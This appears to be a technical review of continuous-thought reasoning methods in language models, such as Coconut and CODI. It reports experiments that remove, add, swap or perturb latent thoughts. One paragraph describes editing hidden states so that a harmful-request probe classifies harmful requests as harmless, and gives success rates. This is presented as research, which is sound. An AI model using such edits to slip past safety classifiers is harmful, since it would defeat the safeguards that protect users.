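A continuous-thought model can still produce an answer with no thoughts because it has direct access to the question. How well this works depends heavily on the task and on how training shaped the thoughts.

### Four ways to train the thoughts

When a model learns to write out its reasoning, training compares each token with a worked solution. A continuous thought has no worked solution to be compared with, because nobody knows which vector would be correct. Four widely studied methods handle this problem differently.

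Coconut's curriculum replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts, and the loss covers only the text that remains after them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used this method to train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on ProsQA. Each of six stages added one thought. The last stage took about 20 of the 50 passes over the data, so by the end the model had gone a long time without training on fewer thoughts.

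This seems to make Coconut forget how to work with fewer thoughts. When Cui and colleagues reduced the number of thoughts and let the model continue freely, it often answered immediately instead of writing out the missing steps. They then mixed earlier stages back into training, with the share of examples from stage i proportional to i + 1. At stage three, for example, 10% of the examples had fully written solutions and 40% had the full number of thoughts. The retrained model wrote out the missing steps again, and its accuracy with the full number of thoughts rose from 34.09% to 41.06% on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K.

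The method in *CODI* (2025) has no stages. One network learns two tasks together. As the teacher, it writes out the solution, and as the student, it produces a fixed number of thoughts, usually six, and then answers. The loss is

L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(distillation)

where the last term pulls the student's hidden state at a key token, just before the answer, towards the teacher's state at the same token. CODI therefore practises answering after six thoughts and never after two or three.

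SIM-CoT adds a training loss to Coconut or CODI that measures how well a decoder can reconstruct each written step from the thought that replaces it. In CoLaR, the target for each thought is the average of the vectors for several consecutive tokens of the worked solution. If each thought covers five tokens, a 30-token solution becomes six thoughts and a 15-token solution becomes three, so CoLaR is trained with different numbers of thoughts.

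Cui and colleagues describe Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and the other two methods as strongly supervised. Weak supervision allows a shortcut. If the network can already compute the answer from the question, minimizing the loss does little to make the thoughts useful.

### Fewer thoughts than in training

Cui and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models with all four methods, or used released ones, and varied the number of thoughts. Their SIM-CoT models were built on CODI. Accuracy generally rose with the number of thoughts on GSM8K-Aug, but most of the curves for ProsQA were flat. A ProsQA question lists facts such as "Tom is a bompus" and "every bompus is a wumpus", then asks which of two categories Tom belongs to.

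CoLaR depends on its thoughts more than CODI does, and its accuracy falls to guessing level when it has none. Cui and colleagues attribute this drop to the stronger supervision. The drop looks like the clearest sign of a model that reasons in its thoughts, but depending on them doesn't make CoLaR more accurate. The Llama version scored only 25.23% on GSM8K-Aug with its thoughts, below the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from the same base model without any. CoLaR's score without thoughts is also weak evidence of how many of the problems require them.

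Cui and colleagues also added random noise to the models' latent input just before the answer. For comparison, they added the same kind of noise to the last reasoning token of a model that writes its reasoning in words. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama models in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K-Aug, normal | GSM8K-Aug, noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97 | 20.61 | 99.40 | 99.40 |
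| CODI | 55.57 | 27.45 | 100.00 | 99.60 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03 | 10.08 | 100.00 | 97.60 |
| CoLaR | 25.23 | 3.32 | 98.20 | 60.92 |
| Written reasoning | 61.74 | 0.03 | 90.60 | 0.40 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each of 2,048 dimensions, which gives a vector about 4,500 units long, compared with 44 for the average thought. Coconut and CODI still answered nearly every ProsQA question correctly, which is good evidence that they didn't need the thought the noise destroyed. But if the noise hit only the last thought, the models could still have used the earlier ones.

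The comparison with written reasoning is less fair than it looks, because the noise must have stopped the model from producing usable answers. Its score of 0.40% is far below what guessing would achieve on a question with two possible answers.

CODI and SIM-CoT make a better comparison, because their normal scores on GSM8K-Aug are almost equal. Under noise, CODI kept about half of its accuracy and SIM-CoT less than a fifth. Training the thoughts to encode written steps seems to have made the model rely more on the thoughts without making it much more accurate. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, where CODI scored 8.87% under noise and SIM-CoT 7.05%.

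Cui and colleagues also made Coconut depend on its thoughts on ProsQA by changing its training in two ways. They mixed in examples from earlier stages, and in the early stages they scored only the next reasoning step, so that the model was trained on the final answer less often. GPT-2 still scored about 94% under noise with either change alone, but only 4.40% with both. With both changes, its accuracy without noise fell from 97.80% to 93.60%, so here too the extra dependence did not improve accuracy. The plain model's score under noise was 97.80% in this experiment and 89.00% in the main one, but that difference is small compared with the fall to 4.40%.

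### When the answer stops changing

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tracked the answer to each question as they reduced the number of continuous thoughts from six to zero. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives the same answer as with all six. The stable match is the smallest number from which the answer stays the same all the way up to six. For example, if a model answers 12, 15, 18, 15, 18, 18 and 18 with zero to six thoughts, the first match is at two thoughts and the stable match is at four.

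On GSM8K-Aug with GPT-2 as the base model, the stable match came on average after 69% of the thoughts for Coconut and 54% for CODI. With Llama, the figures were 23% and 38%. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, a similar benchmark of true-or-false questions, no figure was above 4%. Models that wrote their reasoning in words needed between 47% and 99% of their steps, depending on the benchmark. Both measures use the model's own six-thought answer as the reference, even if it is wrong.

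On the two logic benchmarks, the probability of the final answer was already close to 1 with no continuous thoughts, so adding thoughts could do little to make an unchanged answer more certain.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also kept all six thoughts but replaced each with the average thought at that position, which removes any information specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8K-Aug it fell in all four models, as the table shows (accuracy in per cent).

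| Model | Own thoughts | Average thoughts | Separate model that answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1 | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0 | 31.0 | 30.1 |

With average thoughts, the Llama models did about as well as a direct-answer model, which has no thoughts. CODI's accuracy was also close to the 30% that Cui and colleagues measured with zero thoughts, so nearly all of the benefit of its thoughts seems to come from their content. Coconut lost little accuracy because its thoughts had added little. The GPT-2 models did worse than the direct-answer model, perhaps because average thoughts pushed them toward wrong answers or because they had lost the ability to answer directly.

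In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed every thought from four Coconut models they had fine-tuned for ProsQA: GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two candidate answers instead of having it write one, so a badly formed reply couldn't count as a reasoning failure. Accuracy fell by 1.0 points in one model and 0.7 in another, and didn't change in the other two. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without thoughts, compared with 85.3% for a GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning in words.

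### Three ways of answering in one model

If the thoughts are unnecessary on ProsQA, Coconut's advantage over direct answering may come from the worked solutions in its training data. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can each answer in three modes: directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. A control token selects the mode, and the training loss is the sum of the three modes' losses. The table compares the accuracy of these models, in per cent, with that of models trained separately for each mode.

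| Method and base model | Benchmark | Separate models: direct | Separate models: thoughts | One model: direct | One model: thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA | 76.0 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | ProsQA | 87.8 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | ProsQA | 76.0 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| CODI, Llama | ProsQA | 87.8 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 16.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
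| Coconut, Llama | GSM8K-Aug | 30.1 | 35.7 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | GSM8K-Aug | 16.8 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 33.7 |
| CODI, Llama | GSM8K-Aug | 30.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

The 22-point advantage that Coconut had with GPT-2 on ProsQA disappeared, mainly because direct answering improved by 18 points. The differences on PrOntoQA were just as small. Training on worked solutions therefore accounts for most of the gain previously attributed to continuous thoughts.

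The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. The advantage of thoughts shrank there too, but partly because the models got worse at using them. CODI's score with Llama fell from 56.0% in a dedicated model to 33.7% in the three-mode model. Learning three modes at once may have interfered with the thoughts, in which case the comparison understates their value. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the test, trained a similar three-mode model in 2025. Thoughts raised its score by about five points, from 36.7% to 41.6%, far less than the gap of about 25 points between separately trained models.

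### Whether Coconut searches several paths at once

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut does well on logic puzzles because a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, while a written step has to name one category. If a thought represented all the categories reachable so far, the model could follow every path one step at a time, which is a breadth-first search.

A later theoretical analysis by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed how a two-layer transformer could do this. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe it, the ith thought is the average embedding of the categories reachable in i steps:

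c(i) = (1/|R(i)|) × (sum of u(v) over every category v in R(i))

where R(i) is the set of reachable categories, |R(i)| is their number and u(v) is the embedding of v. After two thoughts, such a search has gone only two steps from the starting point. ProsQA questions need three to six steps, so a model that depended on this search should fail without its thoughts. The fine-tuned Coconut models don't fail.

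Hao and colleagues based their interpretation partly on the probabilities that Coconut assigned to different categories after one or two thoughts. Most of the probability was on one category, with some on the second and third. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category was already the model's final answer, which suggests early commitment more than a search in progress.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied GPT-2's output head to each thought. The final answer dominated from the start. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category dominated at first, and the final answer did so only at the last step.

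Because ProsQA allows a shortcut, Cui and colleagues tested for search on GSM8K-Aug instead, using the retrained Coconut. They ran between one and five thoughts, had the model write the remaining steps 100 times with random sampling, and counted the different results. After one thought, the model produced an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step, so the thoughts seem to leave more possibilities open. However, they expected a breadth-first search to keep accumulating candidates, and the number rose only to 20.4 after two thoughts and fell to 15.8 after five.

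At least one of the 100 answers was correct on 82% of problems after one continuous thought, compared with 62% after one written step, but the most common answer was correct on about 44% in both cases. The greater variety of answers after a thought may only mean that the model was less certain, and fewer possibilities should remain near the end of an arithmetic problem anyway. This test is therefore weaker evidence against search than the results on ProsQA.

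The strongest evidence for search comes from small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with thoughts and 13.8% without. Its thoughts put most weight on the correct next category and some on the alternatives. The drop may exaggerate the role of search, because training taught the model to name the ith category on the path after i thoughts. With no thoughts, it may have named a category near the start of the path.

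Width mattered more than depth in these models. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions per hidden state scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. One with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without. A thought that holds several categories probably needs enough dimensions to keep them apart.

Pretraining may also discourage search. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several tokens, its last layers settled on a narrow set of predictions, and this tendency grew during pretraining. But learning to write out reasoning doesn't prevent search by itself, since the small models still tracked several alternatives when they learned written reasoning first.

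These results are strong evidence that fine-tuned Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA doesn't come from search in the continuous thoughts. Continuous thoughts might still be able to support a search, and the model could be searching inside its ordinary layers while it reads the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge.

### Why arithmetic depends more on the thoughts

A ProsQA question contains both possible answers and every category on the path from the starting point to the correct one, so the model only has to work out which answer is connected to the start. Ordinary layers can join many links in parallel, and the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues covered distances up to 3^L with L layers, so a chain of three to six links doesn't obviously need more than GPT-2's 12 layers. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models use surface cues instead. A flat accuracy curve is consistent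 with both explanations, because in each the model has its answer before the first thought.

In arithmetic problems, the intermediate results usually aren't in the question. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on each of three crosswords and five minutes on each of eight sudokus. To find the total time, the model has to compute 30 and 40 before it can add them. The question also doesn't give it two candidate answers to choose between. GPT-2 models trained to answer directly scored 76.0% on ProsQA but only 16.8% on GSM8K-Aug, so continuous thoughts had much more room to improve accuracy on GSM8K-Aug.

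Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied Coconut's output head to its thoughts on this problem. The top token was 30 at the second thought, 40 at the fifth, and 70 just after the last. They then searched for complete worked solutions across the test set, allowing numbers from the question to fill in for missing inputs. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that each model answered correctly and in 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. The best of five solutions taken from other problems matched in 2% to 8% of cases, so the search rarely found a match by chance.

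Because a number can appear in a thought without the model using it, Cywiński and colleagues swapped CODI's hidden states between problems, and confirmed that the model depends on the intermediate results. On three-step problems, CODI stored the first two results in the third and fifth thoughts.

### Intermediate values on longer problems

The intermediate results become harder to find as problems get longer. When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution in 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI, the share fell from 85% to 20%.

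Liang and Pan studied this decline in small CODI models with three layers and six thoughts. The task was repeated multiplication and addition modulo 50. On two-step problems, the intermediate value was readable in all six thoughts. The last input bypassed the thoughts and went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value. The model therefore performed the final operation after the thoughts had finished.

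The thoughts also contained a lot of duplicate information. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or the markers around them, accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. Restoring access to only the second thought raised accuracy to 97%, while restoring only the sixth raised it to 28%. A model can therefore need the information in its thoughts without needing every thought, which may be why removing a few sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly.

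On three-step problems, most models still formed both intermediate values. With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate value was readable, or sometimes the last two, and this still held at 31 steps. The model could solve some problems without the earlier values because, when the modulus is composite, later steps often make them irrelevant. When the modulus was prime, even the last intermediate value disappeared from the thoughts. With a modulus of 41, CODI scored 8.67% across problems of all lengths, while a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 100%.

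Liang and Pan also varied the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 on 31-step problems. More thoughts didn't reliably produce a longer chain of intermediate values. These appear to be separately trained models, so the result concerns what CODI learns when trained with more thoughts, not how a trained model responds to extra ones.

### More thoughts than in training

There is much less evidence about adding thoughts than about removing them. *Lapras* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about time series, such as health-monitoring data, after six continuous thoughts. The researchers changed only the number of thoughts in the finished model. Average accuracy was 64.82% with one thought, 68.38% with six and 68.07% with eight, so adding two thoughts lowered accuracy by only 0.31 percentage points.

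*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a similar plateau in a hybrid design that refines 150 latent positions in parallel over six loops. A seventh loop brought no further gain. Both tests stop too soon to rule out a later collapse. Ouro's 2.6B Thinking model, for example, lost only a few points at its first extra loop but about half its accuracy by the eighth.

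Training with more thoughts doesn't necessarily help either. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) retrained Coconut on school arithmetic with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 thoughts, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, slightly below the 34.1% of a model that answered directly. Training also becomes slower with more thoughts, because the learning signal has to pass back through them one at a time. In their measurements, training with ten recurrent steps took about ten times as long as with their own method, which trains all its steps in parallel.

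Much longer runs of thoughts are possible in a model that never trained with any. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, used Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and converted each final hidden state h into an input with a fixed matrix:

next input = A·h, with A ≈ W⁺·E

Here E is the matrix of input embeddings and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix W. After a chosen number of thoughts, the model wrote out its reasoning as usual and could still attend to the thoughts.

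On AIME 2025, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of continuous thoughts increased. It peaked at 63.3% with 50 to 60 thoughts, below the 70.0% that the model scored without any, though the difference is only two of the exam's 30 problems. Li and colleagues conclude that fixed budgets are brittle because some problems benefit from a longer latent phase than others.

They therefore let the model switch to writing when a thought decoded to a stop token or when its entropy exceeded 7, the entropy of an even spread over about 1,100 tokens. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, and the model used about a third fewer tokens in total. But with this rule the same model lost two points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a smaller DeepSeek model lost three on AIME.

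Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to use thoughts and stop them at the right point raised its AIME score to 80.0%. A model fine-tuned on the same solutions without thoughts scored 73.3%. This suggests the thoughts themselves helped, though again the difference is just two problems.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a standard Coconut or CODI model trained with six thoughts ran for 12 or 60. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped at six, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the usual number with none. SIM-CoT and CoLaR also seem not to have been tested across thought counts far above their training range. Extra thoughts might do less harm than extra loops, because the model can still attend to the earlier thoughts. But they would also put the answer after an unfamiliar number of positions, and each new thought would build on states that the model never produced in training. A useful test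 would run the same frozen models on both arithmetic and logic problems with up to several times their usual number of thoughts, and force an immediate answer each time.

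## Whether a sharp drop shows that latent steps do the reasoning

If a standard Coconut model collapsed when it ran for 12 thoughts, it would be tempting to conclude that its thoughts do the reasoning. The argument would go like this:

1. The frozen model answers well with its usual number of latent steps and badly with another number.
2. Only the number of steps changed, so that change caused the drop.
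3. Changing the number of idle steps would have made no difference.
4. The latent steps are therefore load-bearing.

Varying only the number of latent steps can show that the change in number caused the drop, but not that the steps do the reasoning. Changing the number of steps that do no reasoning can also affect performance a lot, because the rest of the model has adapted to the state those steps leave behind.

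Suppose the correct answer is a whole number a, and a toy model has worked it out before the first loop. Each loop then just adds 0.3 to the state. After training with eight loops, the output layer has learned to subtract 2.4 and round to the nearest whole number:

state after t loops = a + 0.3·t

output = round(state − 2.4)

The output is correct at seven, eight and nine loops. At six or ten, it is off by 0.6 before rounding, so it rounds to the wrong number. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0% on both sides of the training budget, although none of the loops does any reasoning.

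### Too few steps

A model that runs fewer steps than in training may not have finished the computation. Or it may have the answer in a form that its output layer never learned to read, which is called a readout mismatch. Let A(k) be its accuracy with the usual k steps and A(j) its accuracy with a smaller number j. Let A*(j) be its accuracy after j steps when an experimenter freezes the steps and retrains only the output layer on the states they produce. Then

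A(k) − A(j) = [A(k) − A*(j)] + [A*(j) − A(j)]

The first bracket measures what is still missing after j steps, and the second measures the mismatch. In the toy model, the retrained layer would subtract 0.3·j instead of 2.4, so the mismatch would account for the whole drop.

Real models have readout mismatches too. Wang and Reid read Ouro's hidden states with a lens, a fitted linear map from a state to word predictions. With a lens fitted to the final loop, they could decode only punctuation from loops one to three, but with lenses fitted to the end of each loop, they could decode meaningful content from loop two onwards. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a similar gap in single-pass models, where a fitted lens could read stored facts at earlier layers than the model's own output head could.

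*Inside the Loop* gives an example from permutations. In one looped model, trained probes recovered all twelve nodes the model passed on its way to the answer. In several other training runs, the output head assigned almost no probability to the nodes already passed.

A training loss at every loop should reduce the mismatch, because it trains the output layer to decode every state. Ouro was trained this way. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) asked Ouro 1.4B to turn a list of integers into text and then normalise the text, using functions from a catalogue. After one loop, the model wrote a well-formed call to a function that wasn't in the catalogue and left out the second call. After two loops, it made both calls, but the first function and the link between the calls were still wrong. After three loops, everything was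 correct.

The one-loop output was already a well-formed call, so the output layer could evidently read the state, but the state lacked the right content. But this is only one example, and Ouro's Thinking models can score below chance with one loop. Training with a loss at every loop also changes what a model learns. Chen's graph model, when trained this way, guessed before the necessary information had arrived.

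*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) tests refitting the readout on small models whose accuracy had dropped after a change to the loop. With the loop frozen, retraining the output head and final normalisation for 300 steps recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on one task, and 3,000 steps recovered only slightly more. Some of that recovery came from the additional training, because retraining also helped when the models ran only one loop, where the change has no effect.

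When the researchers also retrained the last layer of the repeated block, the model recovered all of the lost accuracy. But every loop uses that layer, so retraining it changes the computation as well as the readout. A powerful readout could also do the missing reasoning itself. Researchers could check this by fitting the same readout to the state before any latent steps have run. If it does just as well there, its accuracy doesn't depend on the latent steps.

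### Too many steps, or no change

A collapse above the training range is even weaker evidence about what the earlier steps do. It shows that the additional steps changed the state in a way that the output layer couldn't decode correctly. The graph-connectivity model relies entirely on its loops to spread information through the graph, and it collapses when it runs for too long. So does the toy model, whose loops do none of the reasoning.

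Later steps can also do harm within the training range. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) tracks which ProsQA category has the highest probability after each continuous thought. Later thoughts corrected a wrong leading category at a rate of 16.1% and replaced a correct one with a wrong one at a rate of 15.6%. Because these rates are nearly equal, accuracy could stay almost flat while many of the leading categories changed.

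If performance stays flat down to zero latent steps, the model can do the task without them, but the steps may still contain useful information. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points out that when the model has another route from the original input to the answer, a latent state can be informative, and can even improve predictions, without being necessary.

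Exact-match scoring can make any of these changes look more abrupt, as it did for graph connectivity.

### Collapse without content

Replacing continuous thoughts with filler removes their content while keeping their number the same. *CALR* (2026) applies this test to Render-of-Thought, a method that compresses written reasoning by rendering it as images. Removing the latent states, or replacing them with random vectors, cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, so reducing the number of latent steps to zero would have made them look essential. Yet accuracy was 42% when the model received the latent states from a different question, and 43% when it received the same constant states for every question. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but the vectors didn't have to contain information about the question.

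*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) uses a related control for models that answer questions about molecules. It compares latent states with a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that stays the same for every question. If the soft prompt helps as much as the latent states, the benefit doesn't depend on reasoning about the particular question.

The result can depend on what replaces the latent thoughts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all the thoughts in a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. On ProsQA, replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of the model's answers, compared with 0.4% for average thoughts and 1.4% for random vectors of the usual length. A vector of zeros never appeared as an input in training, so it can disrupt the model whether or not the content of the original thoughts mattered.

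*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in chess. Kshirsagar fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to explain a position in five written sections and then choose a move. He later replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal, strong moves. The table shows the results of replacing or removing these thoughts on 1,000 positions. The last column divides the number of legal moves by the number of replies in the required format.

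| Thoughts | Legal moves (%) | Replies in the required format (%) | Legal moves among those replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 56.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 |
| One average thought for every position | 56.5 | 100.0 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 55.5 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| None | 54.7 | 100.0 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 46.1 | 83.3 | 55.3 |
| Zeros | 11.3 | 19.0 | 59.5 |

With zeros in place of the latent thoughts, the share of legal moves fell by 45 points, but only because most replies were malformed. When the model produced a usable reply, its move was legal about as often as before. The thoughts also barely differed from one chess position to another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99.

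Kshirsagar ran the same tests on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing the thoughts with zeros reduced legal moves from 48% to 1% before training and from 58% to 9% after it. Replacing them with average thoughts or noise made little difference at either stage. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption without making it depend on what the thoughts contain.

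The model still wrote three sections of explanation after its latent steps, so it could do any reasoning it needed in words. It also matched a chess engine's preferred move only about 10% of the time, close to the rate for random legal moves, and a model that played well might need its latent steps more.

Kshirsagar contrasts these results with those for Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing those steps with random vectors of the usual length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping them lowered it by 19 points. The content of the latent steps may matter more in mathematics, but a test that includes only solved problems starts at 100%, so a disturbance can lower the score but not raise it.

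### Swapping thoughts between questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four language models on logic puzzles, either to write out their reasoning or to use five Coconut thoughts. They tested the models on MMLU and swapped the reasoning between questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the swap, and the percentage of answers that changed.

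| Model | Written: own | Written: swapped | Written: answers changed | Coconut: own | Coconut: swapped | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping Coconut's thoughts barely changed accuracy, although it changed 8% to 23% of answers. The thoughts therefore had some influence but seem to have contained little that helped answer the questions. This isn't very surprising, because the models had learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles and the test was mostly about knowledge.

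The same team also tried to steer the models by editing their hidden states. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful requests from these states, then looked for the smallest change to a state that would make the probe classify the request as harmless. They counted an edit as a success if the model then responded as though the request were harmless. In Llama 3 8B, edits to the written reasoning succeeded 50% of the time, and edits to Coconut's thoughts succeeded 5% of the time. But in Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%.

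However, a failed edit is hard to interpret. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that task information could still be identified in continuous thoughts even when editing them had little effect. Its explanation is that a change made during latent reasoning can get lost when the model switches back to writing text.

### Visual models that ignore their latent tokens

Some models that reason about images also produce latent tokens, which are meant to serve as intermediate images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models by replacing these tokens with noise, zeros or tokens from an unrelated image, or by skipping them. For each model on each of two visual benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two points of its normal level.

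Replacing latent tokens with zeros was misleading here too. On VisCoT, a set of questions about parts of images, the accuracy of one version of the model Monet was 76% normally, 41% with zeros, and 78% when the latent tokens were skipped.

The models ignored their latent tokens, probably because the tokens contained nothing new. In training, the tokens usually represented a cropped part of the image, which the model already had as input. To test this explanation, Viveiros and colleagues retrained one of the models, LanteRn, on three kinds of data. The first was ordinary images. The second was images with the relevant part hidden, so that only the latent tokens contained it. The third was a four-option puzzle about rotating shapes, where the latent tokens showed the rotation. For each kind, they also trained a version with pause tokens in place of the latent ones. The table gives accuracy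 in per cent.

| Latent tokens at test time | Ordinary images | Hidden region | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the correct helper image | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Computed from an unrelated image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79 | 59 | 34 |

The model came to depend on the latent tokens when they contained something it couldn't easily get from the image. But the top row uses tokens that the researchers computed from helper images. When the model had to produce its own tokens for the rotation puzzle, it scored only 33%, no better than the pause-token model. It had learned to use good latent tokens without learning to make them. The drop from 86% to 25% shows that the tokens' content affects this model's answers, but not that the model can do the reasoning in its own latent steps.

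### Coconut and CODI with matched controls

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with two controls, all based on GPT-2. One control followed Coconut's curriculum but used learned pause tokens, so no hidden state fed into the next thought. The other was Coconut trained with 30% of its examples drawn from other stages of the curriculum. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the usual thoughts and with none.

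| Model | ProsQA, with | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On GSM8K, removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's score by 28 points to 7.7%, but raised the score of the version trained with mixed stages by eight points to 39.1%. That is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write its reasoning, so mixed training probably preserved the ability to write out the steps when there were no thoughts. Coconut's 7.7% is well below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. At least nine points of Coconut's drop therefore seem to come from how it adapted to having thoughts, rather than from the loss of reasoning that only thoughts can do.

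The controls also weaken some of the evidence from reading the latent thoughts. On ProsQA, the pause-token model showed the same apparent breadth-first search as Coconut, with probability shifting towards the right categories from one thought to the next. On GSM8K, correct intermediate results could be read more often from the pause tokens than from CODI's thoughts, although CODI was far more accurate.

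To find out which states affect the answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one question, then on a second question with a different answer. During the second run they copied in states from the first. They measured how far this restored the first run's output:

recovery = 1 − (distance after copying) / (distance without copying)

The distances are KL divergences from the first run's output. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts restored nothing, while copying the question states restored a lot. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together restored more than copying the question states did in Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage version. These thoughts could therefore influence the answer even when the model was given a different question.

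The mixed-stage model is the most informative case because its latent steps affected its answers on GSM8K, yet it was more accurate without them. A model can therefore use latent steps when they are present without needing them.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each thought that most affected the training loss. On GSM8K, removing these directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing them had no effect, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random ones did. Thoughts that the model doesn't need can therefore still affect its answer if directions within them are amplified enough.

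On ProsQA, copying the previous thought predicted Coconut's or CODI's next one about as well as any fitted rule, whereas on GSM8K the thoughts kept changing. This difference fits the other results, but change alone isn't evidence of reasoning, since the toy model's state also changes on every loop.

### How dependence changes during training

The way a model uses its thoughts can also change while its accuracy improves. Jin and colleagues tested this by changing one link in each of 405 ProsQA questions so that the correct answer switched to the other candidate. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly also gave the new correct answer.

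GPT-2 followed the change 72.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, 16.6% with Coconut, 3.8% with CODI and 0.3% when it answered directly. This helps to explain why removing the latent thoughts leaves ProsQA accuracy flat. If Coconut followed the links in its ordinary layers, its answers should have changed when the links did. They usually didn't, which makes it more likely that Coconut relies on surface cues. Disruption from the editing itself doesn't explain this result, because late in training Coconut was 97% accurate after edits that left the answer the same and only 21% accurate after edits that changed it.

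Coconut followed 69.5% of the edits earlier in training, but 28.3% after its second and third thoughts had replaced written steps. Over the same period, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, and replacing the thoughts with noise changed fewer of its answers. When Jin and colleagues postponed the third thought by six passes through the data, the drop in followed edits also came six passes later, so the loss of written steps seems to have caused it.

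The answer format may also matter. The team trained Coconut on the same GSM8K problems in two forms, one where the model chose between two answers and one where it wrote the number. As training went on, noise changed fewer answers in the two-choice version and more in the written one. Format isn't the only possible explanation, because the team trained the two models separately and the incorrect options may have offered clues.

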